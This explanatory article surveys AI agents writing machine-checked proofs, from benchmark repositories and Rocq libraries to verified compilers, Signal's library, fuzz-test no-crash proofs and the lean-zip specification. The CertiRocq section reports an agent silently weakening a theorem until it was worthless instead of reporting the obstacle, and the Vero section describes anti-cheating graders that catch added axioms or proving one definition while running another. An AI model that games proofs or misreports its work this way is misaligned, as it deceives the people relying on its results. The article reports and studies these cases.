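The best agent completed 63% of the repositories but proved no specifications in the hardest ones. One would expect this if the proofs in those repositories all depend on something the agent failed to find. The unsolved repositories involve properties that span several modules, consistency conditions for protocols, or mathematical theories made for that project. Ye and colleagues similarly conclude that agents first needed to build a library of shared lemmas, but instead tried to prove each specification separately.

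When agents could choose the program, they replaced complicated algorithms in easier repositories with simpler ones that met the same specifications. In harder repositories, their rewrites broke proofs or caused build errors in other modules. To guard against cheating, Ye and colleagues used a grader that copies only the permitted parts of the agent's work into a fresh repository and rejects added axioms. It also checks whether the agent used a Lean feature that lets a programmer prove one definition correct and run a different one.

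### When the lemmas already exist

Agents do far better when people have already divided the work into lemmas. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from existing Rocq libraries, kept the statements, and had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 write new proofs. Their system, Aria, is unrelated to ARIA, the British research agency.

Aria gives the agent one lemma at a time and lets it choose its own method. After each attempt, the surrounding program (the *harness*) has Rocq check the file and passes any error back to the agent, which can retry up to 30 times. The harness also stops any command that runs for more than 300 seconds, blocks new imports and checks that the agent hasn't dropped or altered a lemma. The agent has no access to the internet or to earlier versions of the files, so it can't look up the proofs that Kan and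 colleagues removed.

Aria proved all 318 lemmas in reglang, a library about regular languages and the automata that recognise them. It proved about three quarters of them at the first attempt, although one took 5.8 hours. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of the library's theorems. Aria also proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. This took about 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma, and no lemma needed more than 28 retries. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas in RustBelt, a project that uses Iris to show that parts of Rust's standard library are safe.

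The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the old ones. They also tested Aria on 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. None of the lemmas had Lean proofs yet, and Aria proved them all in under two hours. Rocq proofs of these lemmas did exist, though, so the test doesn't fully rule out that the model relied on proofs it had memorized.

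Whatever role memory played, experts had already proved each lemma, and the lemmas it needed were usually just above it in the file. How finely people divide the work also matters. Aria proved 90.3% of the 72 lemmas in the Lean version at the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the 49 lemmas in the Rocq version, which covers the same mathematics.

Open models could do some of this work. Kimi K2.6 and Opus both proved all of a set of 40 Iris lemmas with short proofs, but Kimi took about seven times as long. Kimi often failed on lemmas with proofs longer than about 50 lines, while Opus managed proofs of more than 200 lines.

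### Real issues in Python projects

Ordinary programming tasks don't come with lemmas or a specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied 500 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects that uses hidden tests to check whether a fix works. For each issue, they produced a formal specification, a fix and a proof.

One issue concerns the plotting library Matplotlib, which sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's edges from too few points. The specification requires the box (*x*min, *x*max, *y*min, *y*max) to contain every point, so that

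*x*min ≤ *x* ≤ *x*max and *y*min ≤ *y* ≤ *y*max for every point (*x*, *y*),

and it requires each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a vastly oversized box would pass.

Verifying all the code that a fix calls would take too much work, so Ma and colleagues describe each unchanged function with an axiom, which they test on random inputs and on cases chosen to break it. The proof applies to a version of the fix written in a language that a verifier can handle, such as Lean. An audit then compares that version with the actual Python patch. The connection between the proof and the code that runs therefore depends on testing and on review by other AI systems.

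Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues without help, judged by the hidden tests. With a correct formal specification to verify against, it resolved 95.1%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. About a quarter of the patches that passed all the tests were still wrong on some input.

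The 95.1% figure is probably optimistic for everyday use. When Ma and colleagues built the correct specifications, their system had access to the correct patch and the hidden tests, which a programmer facing a new bug doesn't have, though they checked that the specifications didn't give away the fix. The experiment shows that a good specification is valuable, but someone still has to write it.

### A compiler proof in 96 hours

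Two experience reports describe larger proofs that an expert and an agent produced together. The first, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), describes the CertiRocq proof, which an agent wrote in about four days. The proof covers a compiler step that names every intermediate result, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) becomes "let *a* = *g*(*x*), then compute *f*(*a*)". An earlier proof of a related step, written by hand by experts, is about a third shorter, at 5,294 lines.

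The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, first tried to complete a partial proof of about 1,200 lines that Paraskevopoulou had abandoned, but it stalled and kept repeating similar attempts. Paraskevopoulou started again and told it to follow the experts' proof. The agent wrote the theorem statements and an outline with gaps, then worked through thirteen cases, sometimes for hours without supervision.

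Paraskevopoulou decided the order of work, explained how the two proofs correspond and reviewed the results. The first version of the main theorem applied only to a piece of code by itself, and Paraskevopoulou had to point out that the proof could not reuse it for larger programs. All human input was in ordinary language except for two commands near the end of one file, which Paraskevopoulou corrected by hand. That file was conceptually the simplest, but the agent had copied the old proof whole and tried to fix the errors one at a time. It also could not see the remaining goals inside a proof, so every small repair required a full recompilation.

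The most serious problem involved programs that never finish. The standard way to show that the compiled program also runs forever is to give both programs a budget of steps. Whenever the source program runs out of a budget *f*, the compiled program must run out of some budget *g* with

*g* ≥ *f*.

This fails here because the compiled program can take fewer steps. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and two in the compiled code. With a budget of two, the source program runs out of steps, but the compiled program finishes with that budget or any larger one.

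The agent removed the condition *g* ≥ *f* from the theorem and set *g* to zero instead of reporting the obstacle. Rocq accepted this part of the theorem, but it had become worthless because every program runs out of a budget of zero steps. The change was discovered when the agent tried to prove the top-level theorem. The agent later identified the problem correctly and gave a counterexample, but couldn't fix it. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

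Paraskevopoulou did not record the hours of human work, so the 96 hours measure how long the project took, not how much labour it needed.

### The Move borrow checker

The second report describes a proof written with no earlier proof to copy. Move is a programming language for contracts on blockchains, where a bug can let someone steal money. Its borrow checker rejects programs that could leave a reference pointing at data that no longer exists. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new design for the checker and proves the design sound in Lean. Coauthor Ilya Sergey produced the Lean version with Claude Code.

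The checker records, for each pair of references, which sequences of fields lead from one to the other. If *r* points to a record and *q* points to its field *f*, the path from *r* to *q* is *f*. Overwriting the whole record through *r* could leave *q* pointing at nothing. The checker therefore allows a write through *r* only if

paths(*r*, *q*) ⊆ {ε} for every reference *q*,

where ε is the empty path. In this example the path is *f*, so the checker rejects the write. Regular expressions, a standard notation for sets of sequences, describe the paths even when loops make the set infinite.

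The main theorem states that a program accepted by the checker never follows a dangling reference. To prove it, Sergey needed an invariant with 35 clauses and had to show that each of 41 kinds of step preserves all of them. That gives

41 × 35 = 1,435

combinations, the same kind of growth that made seL4's proofs so laborious. The agent handled the routine cases well. It was best at repairs: when Sergey extended the language with vectors, it updated more than 30 files in a day. It also proposed most of the 35 clauses, usually after a case had failed, and Sergey decided whether to keep, change or reject each one. This goes further than merely filling in proofs, although an expert was judging every suggestion.

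Sergey wrote the checker's rules, divided large proofs into named lemmas and stopped attempts that weren't making progress. Without his guidance, the agent often chose the wrong strategy for a new kind of statement. To show that a write can't damage other references, it tried to prove that paths connect all the references, which is false. The correct argument is that the old and new values have the same type, so every path through the old value still exists in the new one. That argument fails for types whose values can take several forms with different fields. The agent suggested a representation that didn't help, and Sergey solved the problem by giving every value the fields of all the forms and filling the unused ones with defaults.

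Failed proof attempts also revealed three errors in the rules. Two were mistakes in the Lean version, and the third was a fault in the new design that made it reject some valid programs. The Move team confirmed and fixed this fault.

The development has about 39,000 lines and took 27 working days. The slides by Lean's developers give an estimate of five to six months without AI, which would make the work with AI four to five times as fast. Nowacki and colleagues say that such a project would traditionally take a person-year, which would make it eight or nine times as fast. Both comparisons rest on estimates, since nobody did the same work by hand.

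The production version of the checker is separate code that was not yet in use when Nowacki and colleagues wrote their paper. They compared the Lean version with the Move compiler on 156 test programs. They also ran the production version on all 292,141 packages published on the Sui blockchain, and it accepted every one. These are strong tests, but the proof covers the checker's design, not the production code.

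### Where success falls off

A project's length is a poor predictor of whether agents will fail. Aria proved thousands of lemmas and Sergey's project reached 39,000 lines, but no agent could complete any of ten much smaller projects in Vero. The main difference is who found the lemmas and invariants. For Iris, experts had found them years earlier. For CertiRocq, the agent could adapt them from a finished proof, and for Move, Sergey rejected the bad ones.

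This fits how agents learn from errors. Error messages help them repair a single step. But when a lemma is false or an invariant is too weak, the agent sees only repeated failures, much like those it would see with a true but difficult lemma. It may then keep trying to prove something false, as happened with Move, or change the theorem, as happened with CertiRocq.

Agents working alone can now handle most single functions that come with a complete specification, and many small repositories. They succeed less often when one property depends on many modules at once and nobody has worked out the lemmas that connect them. They can still handle larger programs if the task divides into independent parts. In the RISC-V interpreter, for example, the agent could verify most instructions separately. According to the Lean slides, an AI system has also converted the compression library zlib to Lean and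 proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original.

Most of the new programs in these experiments consist of pure functions, which compute a result from their inputs and change nothing else. Fang and Xiong's agent left input, output and memory allocation to a layer of ordinary C++ without a proof. Hardly any of the programs are concurrent. Aria proved lemmas about a logic for concurrency and about existing Rust types, but it didn't write any concurrent code. Operating systems and databases depend heavily on side effects and concurrency, so a high score in Lean is weak evidence of how well an agent would do at writing a verified replacement for one of them.

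## Proving properties of software already in use

The agents in the last section could choose a design that suited the proof, but software already in use has a design that programmers chose long ago, usually for speed. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that cryptographic code in real products rarely looks like the clean algorithm in the standard, because it is full of bit manipulation, special processor instructions and layers for different machines. Verifying that code in place leaves it almost unchanged, so the switching cost *S* is close to zero and lowering the cost of proof brings an immediate benefit.

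To prove properties of a Rust file or an executable in a proof assistant, someone first has to express the program as a mathematical definition. They can translate its source code, or define how the processor executes instructions and prove what happens when it runs the compiled program.

### Translating Rust into Lean

Aeneas, a tool from researchers at Inria and Microsoft, turns Rust programs into Lean definitions. Take the faulty midpoint formula again, as a Rust function on unsigned 32-bit numbers:

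`fn mid(low: u32, high: u32) -> u32 { (low + high) / 2 }`

In the Lean version, the addition returns either a number or a failure, so proving that `mid` never fails also requires a limit on the sum, this time 2³² − 1.

The translation also removes most of the need to reason about memory. In C, two pointers may refer to the same place, so a proof has to consider whether each write changes some other value. Rust's compiler ensures that while one reference can change a value, no other part of the program can use that value. This lets Aeneas turn a function that changes a value into one that returns the new value.

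Functions that return a reference need more care. Suppose `choose(b, x, y)` returns a reference to *x* if *b* is true and to *y* otherwise, and the caller may then change whichever it received. Aeneas gives the Lean version two results, the chosen value and a function *back* that puts the final value where it belongs:

choose(true, *x*, *y*) = (*x*, back), where back(*z*) = (*z*, *y*);
choose(false, *x*, *y*) = (*y*, back), where back(*z*) = (*x*, *z*).

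If *x* is 3 and *y* is 8, and the caller chooses *x* and adds 1, then back(4) gives (4, 8) without using memory addresses.

Hax, another translator, works similarly but accepts fewer uses of references. Both tools mainly handle "safe" Rust. When a program bypasses the compiler's rules or shares memory between threads, users typically have to describe the affected functions by hand, and those descriptions become part of the trusted base.

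Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in formal methods, used both tools in a project for the Ethereum blockchain. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a pipeline that translates Rust libraries such as Plonky3 and RISC Zero into Lean. These libraries produce zero-knowledge proofs, short cryptographic objects that convince one computer that another ran a program correctly. One step of the method, called folding, halves the length of a polynomial *f*. It splits *f* into its even and odd parts,

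*f*(*x*) = *e*(*x*²) + *x* · *o*(*x*²),

and combines them with a random number β into *g*(*y*) = *e*(*y*) + β · *o*(*y*). An implementation usually works with values of the polynomial instead of its coefficients, so it computes

*g*(*x*²) = (*f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*))/2 + β · (*f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*))/(2*x*).

The two formulas agree because the sum in the first bracket is 2*e*(*x*²) and the difference in the second is 2*x* · *o*(*x*²). To verify the code, someone must prove that the translated Rust function computes the polynomial in the abstract definition. Runtime Verification takes its abstract definitions from two Lean libraries, ArkLib and CompPoly. The company warns that a bug in a single folding step would silently invalidate every proof the system produces. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that Microsoft applies Aeneas to SymCrypt,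 its cryptographic library.

A language model can also write the Lean version of a program itself, replacing the translator. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the company's toolkit for building agents this way, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct. The theorems are about the model's version of the program. If the model wrote `low + high` as a sum of unlimited whole numbers, it could prove the midpoint formula correct, just as Bentley did. A translator like Aeneas can have bugs too, but it follows fixed rules, so people can inspect and test it once and then use it on many programs.

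### Proving claims about the compiled program

The alternative is to ignore the source code. On a 64-bit Arm processor, a compiler can reduce `mid` to an addition, a shift to the right by one bit and a return. To reason about these instructions, someone defines the state of the machine (its registers, its memory and the position of the next instruction) and describes each instruction as a function from one state to the next. Running the three instructions then leaves the result

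⌊((low + high) mod 2³²) / 2⌋,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If low and high are both 2³¹, the sum wraps round to 0, so the function returns 0 instead of 2³¹. Here the program gives a wrong answer, while in the Aeneas version it fails. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Rust normally stops on overflow in test builds and wraps round in release builds. A proof about the binary deals with whichever build people actually analysed.

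These proofs are much longer because the compiler discards names and types and rearranges loops, so the proof has to recover facts that were obvious in the source. For every write to memory, it must show that the address lies inside the intended block and not, for example, in the part of memory that holds the function's return address. There are so many of these tedious arguments that a human team would rarely have taken them on for a large program. The seL4 team did so for its small kernel after finishing the proof about the C code, which took another two person-years.

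The extra work makes a different set of components trustworthy:

| Must be correct | Proof about translated Rust | Proof about the binary |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and proof checker | yes | yes |
| Translator from Rust to Lean | yes | no |
| Compiler and linker | yes | no |
| Formal model of the processor | no | yes |
| Model of operating-system calls | if the verified code makes any | if the verified code makes any |
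| Hardware | yes | yes |

The processor model is a large document, but many projects can share one. RISC-V has a public model in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Proof assistants can't read Sail directly, so this route may also need a translator. A verification project for SP1, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs for RISC-V programs, combines both routes. The Ethereum Foundation lists the parts of the project that must still be trusted, including the Sail model, the translations from Sail and Rust to Lean, and the theorem statements.

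A proof about a binary applies only to that binary. A new compiler version, or a build for another processor, produces different instructions from the same source, so the proof has to be repaired or redone.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal's library

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had proved security properties of libsignal. The messaging app Signal uses this library to encrypt messages, and WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol. The agents worked on the library compiled for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux, with a small amount of added code to make it run.

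Putting together Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work went roughly as follows:

1. People decided what to cover and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others.
2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a process and answers its calls.
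3. People and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the instructions in the binary.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check.

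The proof therefore has two main parts. The first shows that the compiled program behaves as the code's specification describes, and the second shows that a program with this behaviour keeps messages secure. Together they give a security theorem about the binary, which a proof about the protocol's design alone could not provide. DeepMind's researchers told ETV Bharat that real vulnerabilities often lie in the gap between design and implementation.

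According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description being correct, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. A team can read 26,000 lines, though that is more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. If the 1% that the agents flagged refers to the Lean text, it adds another 65,000 lines or so. The processor description needs careful review because agents wrote its first version, and an error in it could mean that a theorem proved in Lean doesn't hold on a real phone.

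### What the Signal theorems cover

The proofs cover the two parts of the protocol that create encryption keys. PQXDH starts a conversation, even when the recipient is offline, by using keys that the recipient has left on a server. It combines several secrets into one shared key:

key = KDF(DH₁, DH₂, DH₃, DH₄, SS).

KDF is a function that turns its inputs into a key that looks random. Each DH is the result of a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two people derive a common secret from public values. The fourth DH is optional. SS comes from a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker who recorded the exchange would have to break both methods to learn the key. Libnanews points out that authentication, which assures each person of the other's identity, still depends on the older method.

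After that, the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. In simplified form, each chain key *k*ₙ produces a message key *m*ₙ and the next chain key:

(*k*ₙ₊₁, *m*ₙ) = KDF(*k*ₙ).

The phone then deletes *k*ₙ. Someone who steals *k*ₙ₊₁ can't run KDF backwards to read earlier messages. They could compute later keys in the same chain, so the two phones regularly mix in fresh secrets that the thief doesn't have. The Triple Ratchet uses a quantum-resistant source of secrets alongside the older one. The agents proved confidentiality, authentication and the protection of messages sent before and after certain temporary compromises. An attacker who stays on the phone can keep reading messages even when the keys change.

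Lower-level cryptography appears in the proofs only as contracts and assumptions. A contract might state that the elliptic-curve code returns the correct point, which someone could prove separately. Other assumptions, such as that no practical attack can reverse KDF, cannot be proved with current mathematics. Every cryptographic proof of this kind needs a similar assumption.

To test the method, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failure to prove it secure, since agents also fail on correct programs. It shows that the specifications are strong enough to rule out at least these two real bugs, but not how many unknown ones they would catch. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified.

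The proof is about one binary, so it doesn't carry over to another company's program such as WhatsApp, despite ETV Bharat's headline claim that the work proved WhatsApp's encryption too. It doesn't cover the whole Signal app either. It probably wouldn't catch a malicious version of the app with extra code that copies messages, an example Tom's Hardware gives. DeepMind's researchers say the proof reaches the exact code that runs on devices. Given the Linux build and the surrounding code, it would be safer to say that it reaches compiled code very close to what phones run.

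The project took four weeks. Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind say that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method. The Signal Foundation's earlier work on parts of the code sped up the project, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. DeepMind did the work for free and hasn't disclosed what it cost. Most of the effort went into specifications rather than proofs, so four weeks of calendar time may include a lot of expert labour.

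### From fuzz tests to proofs

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, set out to prove a much weaker property of far more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzz tests on open-source projects. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library, for example as an image to decode. A fuzzer runs the test repeatedly with different bytes and checks for crashes. It can't try every possible input. Trying all 2⁶⁴ inputs of just eight bytes, at a million per second, would take more than half a million years.

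Claude turned these tests into specifications. For a test with entry point *t*, the theorem has roughly the form

for every input *d* shorter than 64 MB, *t*(*d*) exits normally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test entry points run without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Rocq checked the proofs against a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

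This choice saves a great deal of work because the maintainers have already written the tests. The tests also show how to call each library correctly, which a newcomer would otherwise have to work out. No-crash properties have an obvious meaning, so few people will dispute that they are desirable.

Smith (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) writes of a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. They may be counting different things. Even the lower figure is about 750,000 lines per entry point, almost four times the length of the entire handwritten seL4 proof. Nobody will read proofs this long, so confidence in them depends on the checker and the theorem statements.

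Failed proofs led Claude to real bugs, some of which had escaped detection for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists several:

- a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory;
- a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory;
- a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order of operations on open files;
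- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files;
- a logic error that let a program get around a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder bug resembles the one in Bloch's binary search, since ordinary tests almost never use data large enough to expose it. The faulty counter has a similar problem in the other direction. An unsigned counter that goes one below zero wraps round to the largest number it can hold, so a check for remaining space can pass when no space is left. Claude also corrected bugs it found and proved the new versions, so some of the proofs cover corrected code rather than the original. RBC-Ukraine reported hundreds of hidden errors, but it was relaying another outlet, and the examples are better evidence than the total.

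### The limits of a no-crash proof

A library can have all of these proofs and still give wrong answers. The binary search that always returns −1 never crashes, and an image decoder that turns every picture black could also be proved never to crash. The proofs cover results only where a maintainer has written assertions about them into the fuzz tests.

Another Anthropic publication, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), deals with the bugs that this leaves. It defines logic bugs as violations of the implicit rules for how software should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. An access check can run normally and still let in the wrong user, so for many attackers a logic bug is as useful as a memory error. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and reports that the simplest worked best. Such a search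 does not guarantee that no bugs remain.

The proofs also cover only single-threaded RISC-V programs whose libraries are all built into one file, while most people run builds for Intel, AMD or Arm processors. In principle, the proof about the binary removes the need to trust a compiler, but users of another build still have to trust theirs. Compilers may also treat C's undefined operations, such as signed overflow, differently on each processor. If a RISC-V build handled such an operation harmlessly but an Intel build of the same source didn't, the proof about the RISC-V build wouldn't reveal the problem. A source-level proof that no undefined operation ever occurs would protect both builds, as long as the compilers are correct.

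The bugs are still real and correcting them is still useful, since most of them presumably lie in source code that all the builds share. For maintainers, the corrections may well be the most valuable part of the project.

### Curve arithmetic for $467

Another AI system had already written a proof for curve25519-dalek, one of the components that AlphaProof Code assumed to be correct. Curve25519-dalek is a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, and Signal runs code from its lineage. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents the system, CryptoProver, which wrote a new proof of the library in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees, without changing any executable code.

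The AI proof that cost under $500 verifies a library that does arithmetic for the Signal protocol, but it doesn't verify the protocol itself. The library has no messages, conversations or changing keys, so its proof can't establish any of the properties in DeepMind's theorems.

Verifying the arithmetic is still demanding. The library calculates with numbers modulo *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which are too large for one processor register. On 64-bit machines it stores each number in five parts:

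value(*a*) = *a*₀ + 2⁵¹*a*₁ + 2¹⁰²*a*₂ + 2¹⁵³*a*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*a*₄.

Multiplication should satisfy

value(*a* × *b*) ≡ value(*a*) · value(*b*) (mod *p*).

The product of *a*₁ and *b*₄ belongs at position 2⁵¹ · 2²⁰⁴ = 2²⁵⁵, beyond the five parts. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 modulo *p*, the program multiplies that product by 19 and adds it at the bottom. The lowest part of the result therefore starts out as

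*a*₀*b*₀ + 19(*a*₁*b*₄ + *a*₂*b*₃ + *a*₃*b*₂ + *a*₄*b*₁).

If every part is smaller than 2⁵⁴, this sum is below 77 · 2¹⁰⁸, which is less than 2¹¹⁵ and fits in a 128-bit variable. The multiplication function therefore needs the precondition that all parts are below 2⁵⁴, and every function that passes it a number has to guarantee this. Users of the library never see such conditions. CryptoProver had to find and prove internal specifications like this, not just prove lemmas that people had supplied.

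It did receive the contracts for the public functions and a fixed library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms that it was allowed to trust. That library includes Verus's standard library, so this is source-level verification with a solver, without translation into Lean. The compiler, Verus and its solver remain in the trusted base.

An earlier proof of the same code took three people five months. Comparing that with 11.4 hours overstates the AI system's advantage, because people had already decided what the public functions should do and which facts to trust, and the model may have seen parts of the earlier proof in training. Sun and colleagues also had CryptoProver verify an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no previous proof, using the published internet standard as the specification. That is a better test of whether the method works on new code.

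Joining this proof to DeepMind's would replace one of the assumptions with a theorem. One proof is about Rust source code in Verus and the other is about Arm instructions in Lean, so someone would first have to show that the two contracts mean the same thing and that the compiled arithmetic matches the source.

### Signal Shot

Signal Shot, a public project to verify the Signal messaging stack, could avoid some of this mismatch by keeping its proofs in one system. Slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describe it as a joint effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. The project uses Aeneas to bring Rust code into Lean, and draws on Mathlib and CSLib, a newer library of basic computer science. The foundation funds the project, and Runtime Verification plans to take part.

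Signal Shot was already under way when DeepMind's result came out. It is still useful because it works from the source code that Signal's programmers edit, so they could in principle see which function broke a proof after a change. Its proofs will depend on the Rust compiler being correct, while DeepMind's do not. DeepMind is publishing its specifications and proofs, so Signal Shot may be able to reuse the protocol theorems, which don't depend on the processor. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, welcomed the new work and noted that earlier verification had covered smaller portions of the code.

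### Strength, size and cost compared

Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, complains that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified". The projects here bear him out:

| Project | What the proof establishes | Code | Human work | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | The C code does only what a full specification permits | About 7,500 lines of C | 20.5 person-years for the correctness proof | $362 per line, including the kernel's development |
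| AlphaProof Code | Confidentiality, authentication and protection around some compromises, assuming the low-level cryptography | Core protocol code in one Arm build of libsignal | Experts helped write specifications, reviewed them all and checked the flagged 1% | Four weeks; cost undisclosed |
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crash, memory error or failed assertion for inputs under 64 MB | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, as RISC-V builds | Maintainers had already written the fuzz tests | Anthropic expects costs to fall as models improve and proofs are reused |
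| CryptoProver | Public functions meet their contracts | Rust source of Curve25519-dalek | People supplied the contracts and trusted facts | 11.4 hours; $466.99 in model fees |

The rows differ too much to support a single price per line, but they show where human work was needed. Anthropic could cover 123 libraries because one simple property suits them all and the tests already existed. For libsignal, experts had to define what security means for one protocol. CryptoProver's low cost excludes the human work of writing such a definition. None of these projects shows AI providing a strong, specific guarantee for a large existing program without substantial help from people who understand it.

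Agents have written proofs on the scale of seL4's or larger for code that others designed, well beyond the small functions and prepared repositories described in the previous section. When many products already include a library, a verified version can reach users through an ordinary update.

A later update can break more of a proof about a binary than of a proof about an Aeneas translation, because recompiling can move almost every address even after a small edit, while a fresh translation changes mainly where the source changed. Claude's new proofs for corrected libraries show that agents can redo this work after a bug fix, but a project would still have to delay releases until the proofs are ready or let users run unproved code in the meantime.

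## Where the specification comes from and who checks it

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what people want. Writing the specification used to be a small part of the work. For seL4, the abstract specification took only about 3% of the combined work on the specification and its proofs. If AI made those proofs take a hundredth of the work, the specification would be about three quarters of what remained.

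Kleppmann predicted this shift in December 2025, and by September 2026 Tolmach and Klaus thought it had happened. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Someone has to decide whether to prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one part of the program can't block the others, and whether the proof should assume that memory can run out. A prover can start only after people have made these choices, and if they choose the wrong property, even a valid proof won't show that the queue does what they need.

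### What the lean-zip theorem leaves open

The conversion of zlib to Lean, known as lean-zip, shows how much can depend on the choice of theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the library, passed the test suite "and then proved that the code is correct". De Moura created Lean, and the slide gives one theorem as the example. For all data *d* smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level *ℓ*,

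decompress(compress(*d*, *ℓ*)) = *d*.

This is a useful guarantee, because a compressor that loses data is worse than none. But two functions that change nothing also satisfy it. Let compress(*d*, *ℓ*) = *d* and decompress(*z*) = *z*. Then

decompress(compress(*d*, *ℓ*)) = decompress(*d*) = *d*.

By June 2026, slides by Lean FRO showed a version of the theorem that covers all data up to a maximum output size set by the caller. The do-nothing pair satisfies this version too. A decompressor that ignores the maximum also satisfies it, since the theorem only requires success on data within the limit.

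To exclude such programs, someone has to define the file format. Let meaning(*z*) be the data that the zlib standard assigns to a valid compressed file *z*. Leaving size limits aside, conformity to the format needs two statements:

- meaning(compress(*d*, *ℓ*)) = *d* for all data *d* and every level *ℓ*;
- decompress(*z*) = meaning(*z*) for every valid file *z*.

The do-nothing pair fails both statements. Together they imply the original theorem, and the second also covers files that other programs compressed, which the original does not.

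Even these statements don't require the files to get smaller. The format lets a program store data uncompressed, with short headers in between, so a compressor that did only this would conform. No lossless compressor can shorten every file, so the specification can't require it. There are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shortened them all would give two of them the same output, and no decompressor could tell them apart. A specification can limit how much a file may grow, but people still have to measure compression on typical files.

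In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes reports that lean-zip's developers proved the round-trip theorem and further theorems about the compressed format, its coding scheme and its checksums. To look for errors that the proofs had missed, kirancodes had Claude test the program with fuzzers, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

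One bug was in the module that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive contains a directory that gives the size of each compressed file. The module requested that many bytes without checking the number against the archive's actual size, so a 156-byte archive whose directory listed a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum overflows, as Bloch's midpoint did, and wraps round to a small number. The program then writes far beyond the reserved space. The fault is in the trusted base, so a better specification of lean-zip would not have removed it.

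The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorems than the number of runs suggests, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output. Claude credited Lean's type system with preventing the memory errors that have affected zlib for decades. The archive bug is more useful to anyone writing a specification. Users would assume that a "verified zlib" could safely open a file from a stranger, but nobody had stated that as a theorem.

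### Specifications from published standards

People don't always have to write a specification from scratch. Keles points out that algorithms, data structures, protocols, file formats and safety-critical systems typically have formal specifications, while most software has none. This partly explains why cryptography and compression appear so often among verified programs. CryptoProver, for example, could take its specification of the ChaCha20 cipher from an internet standard.

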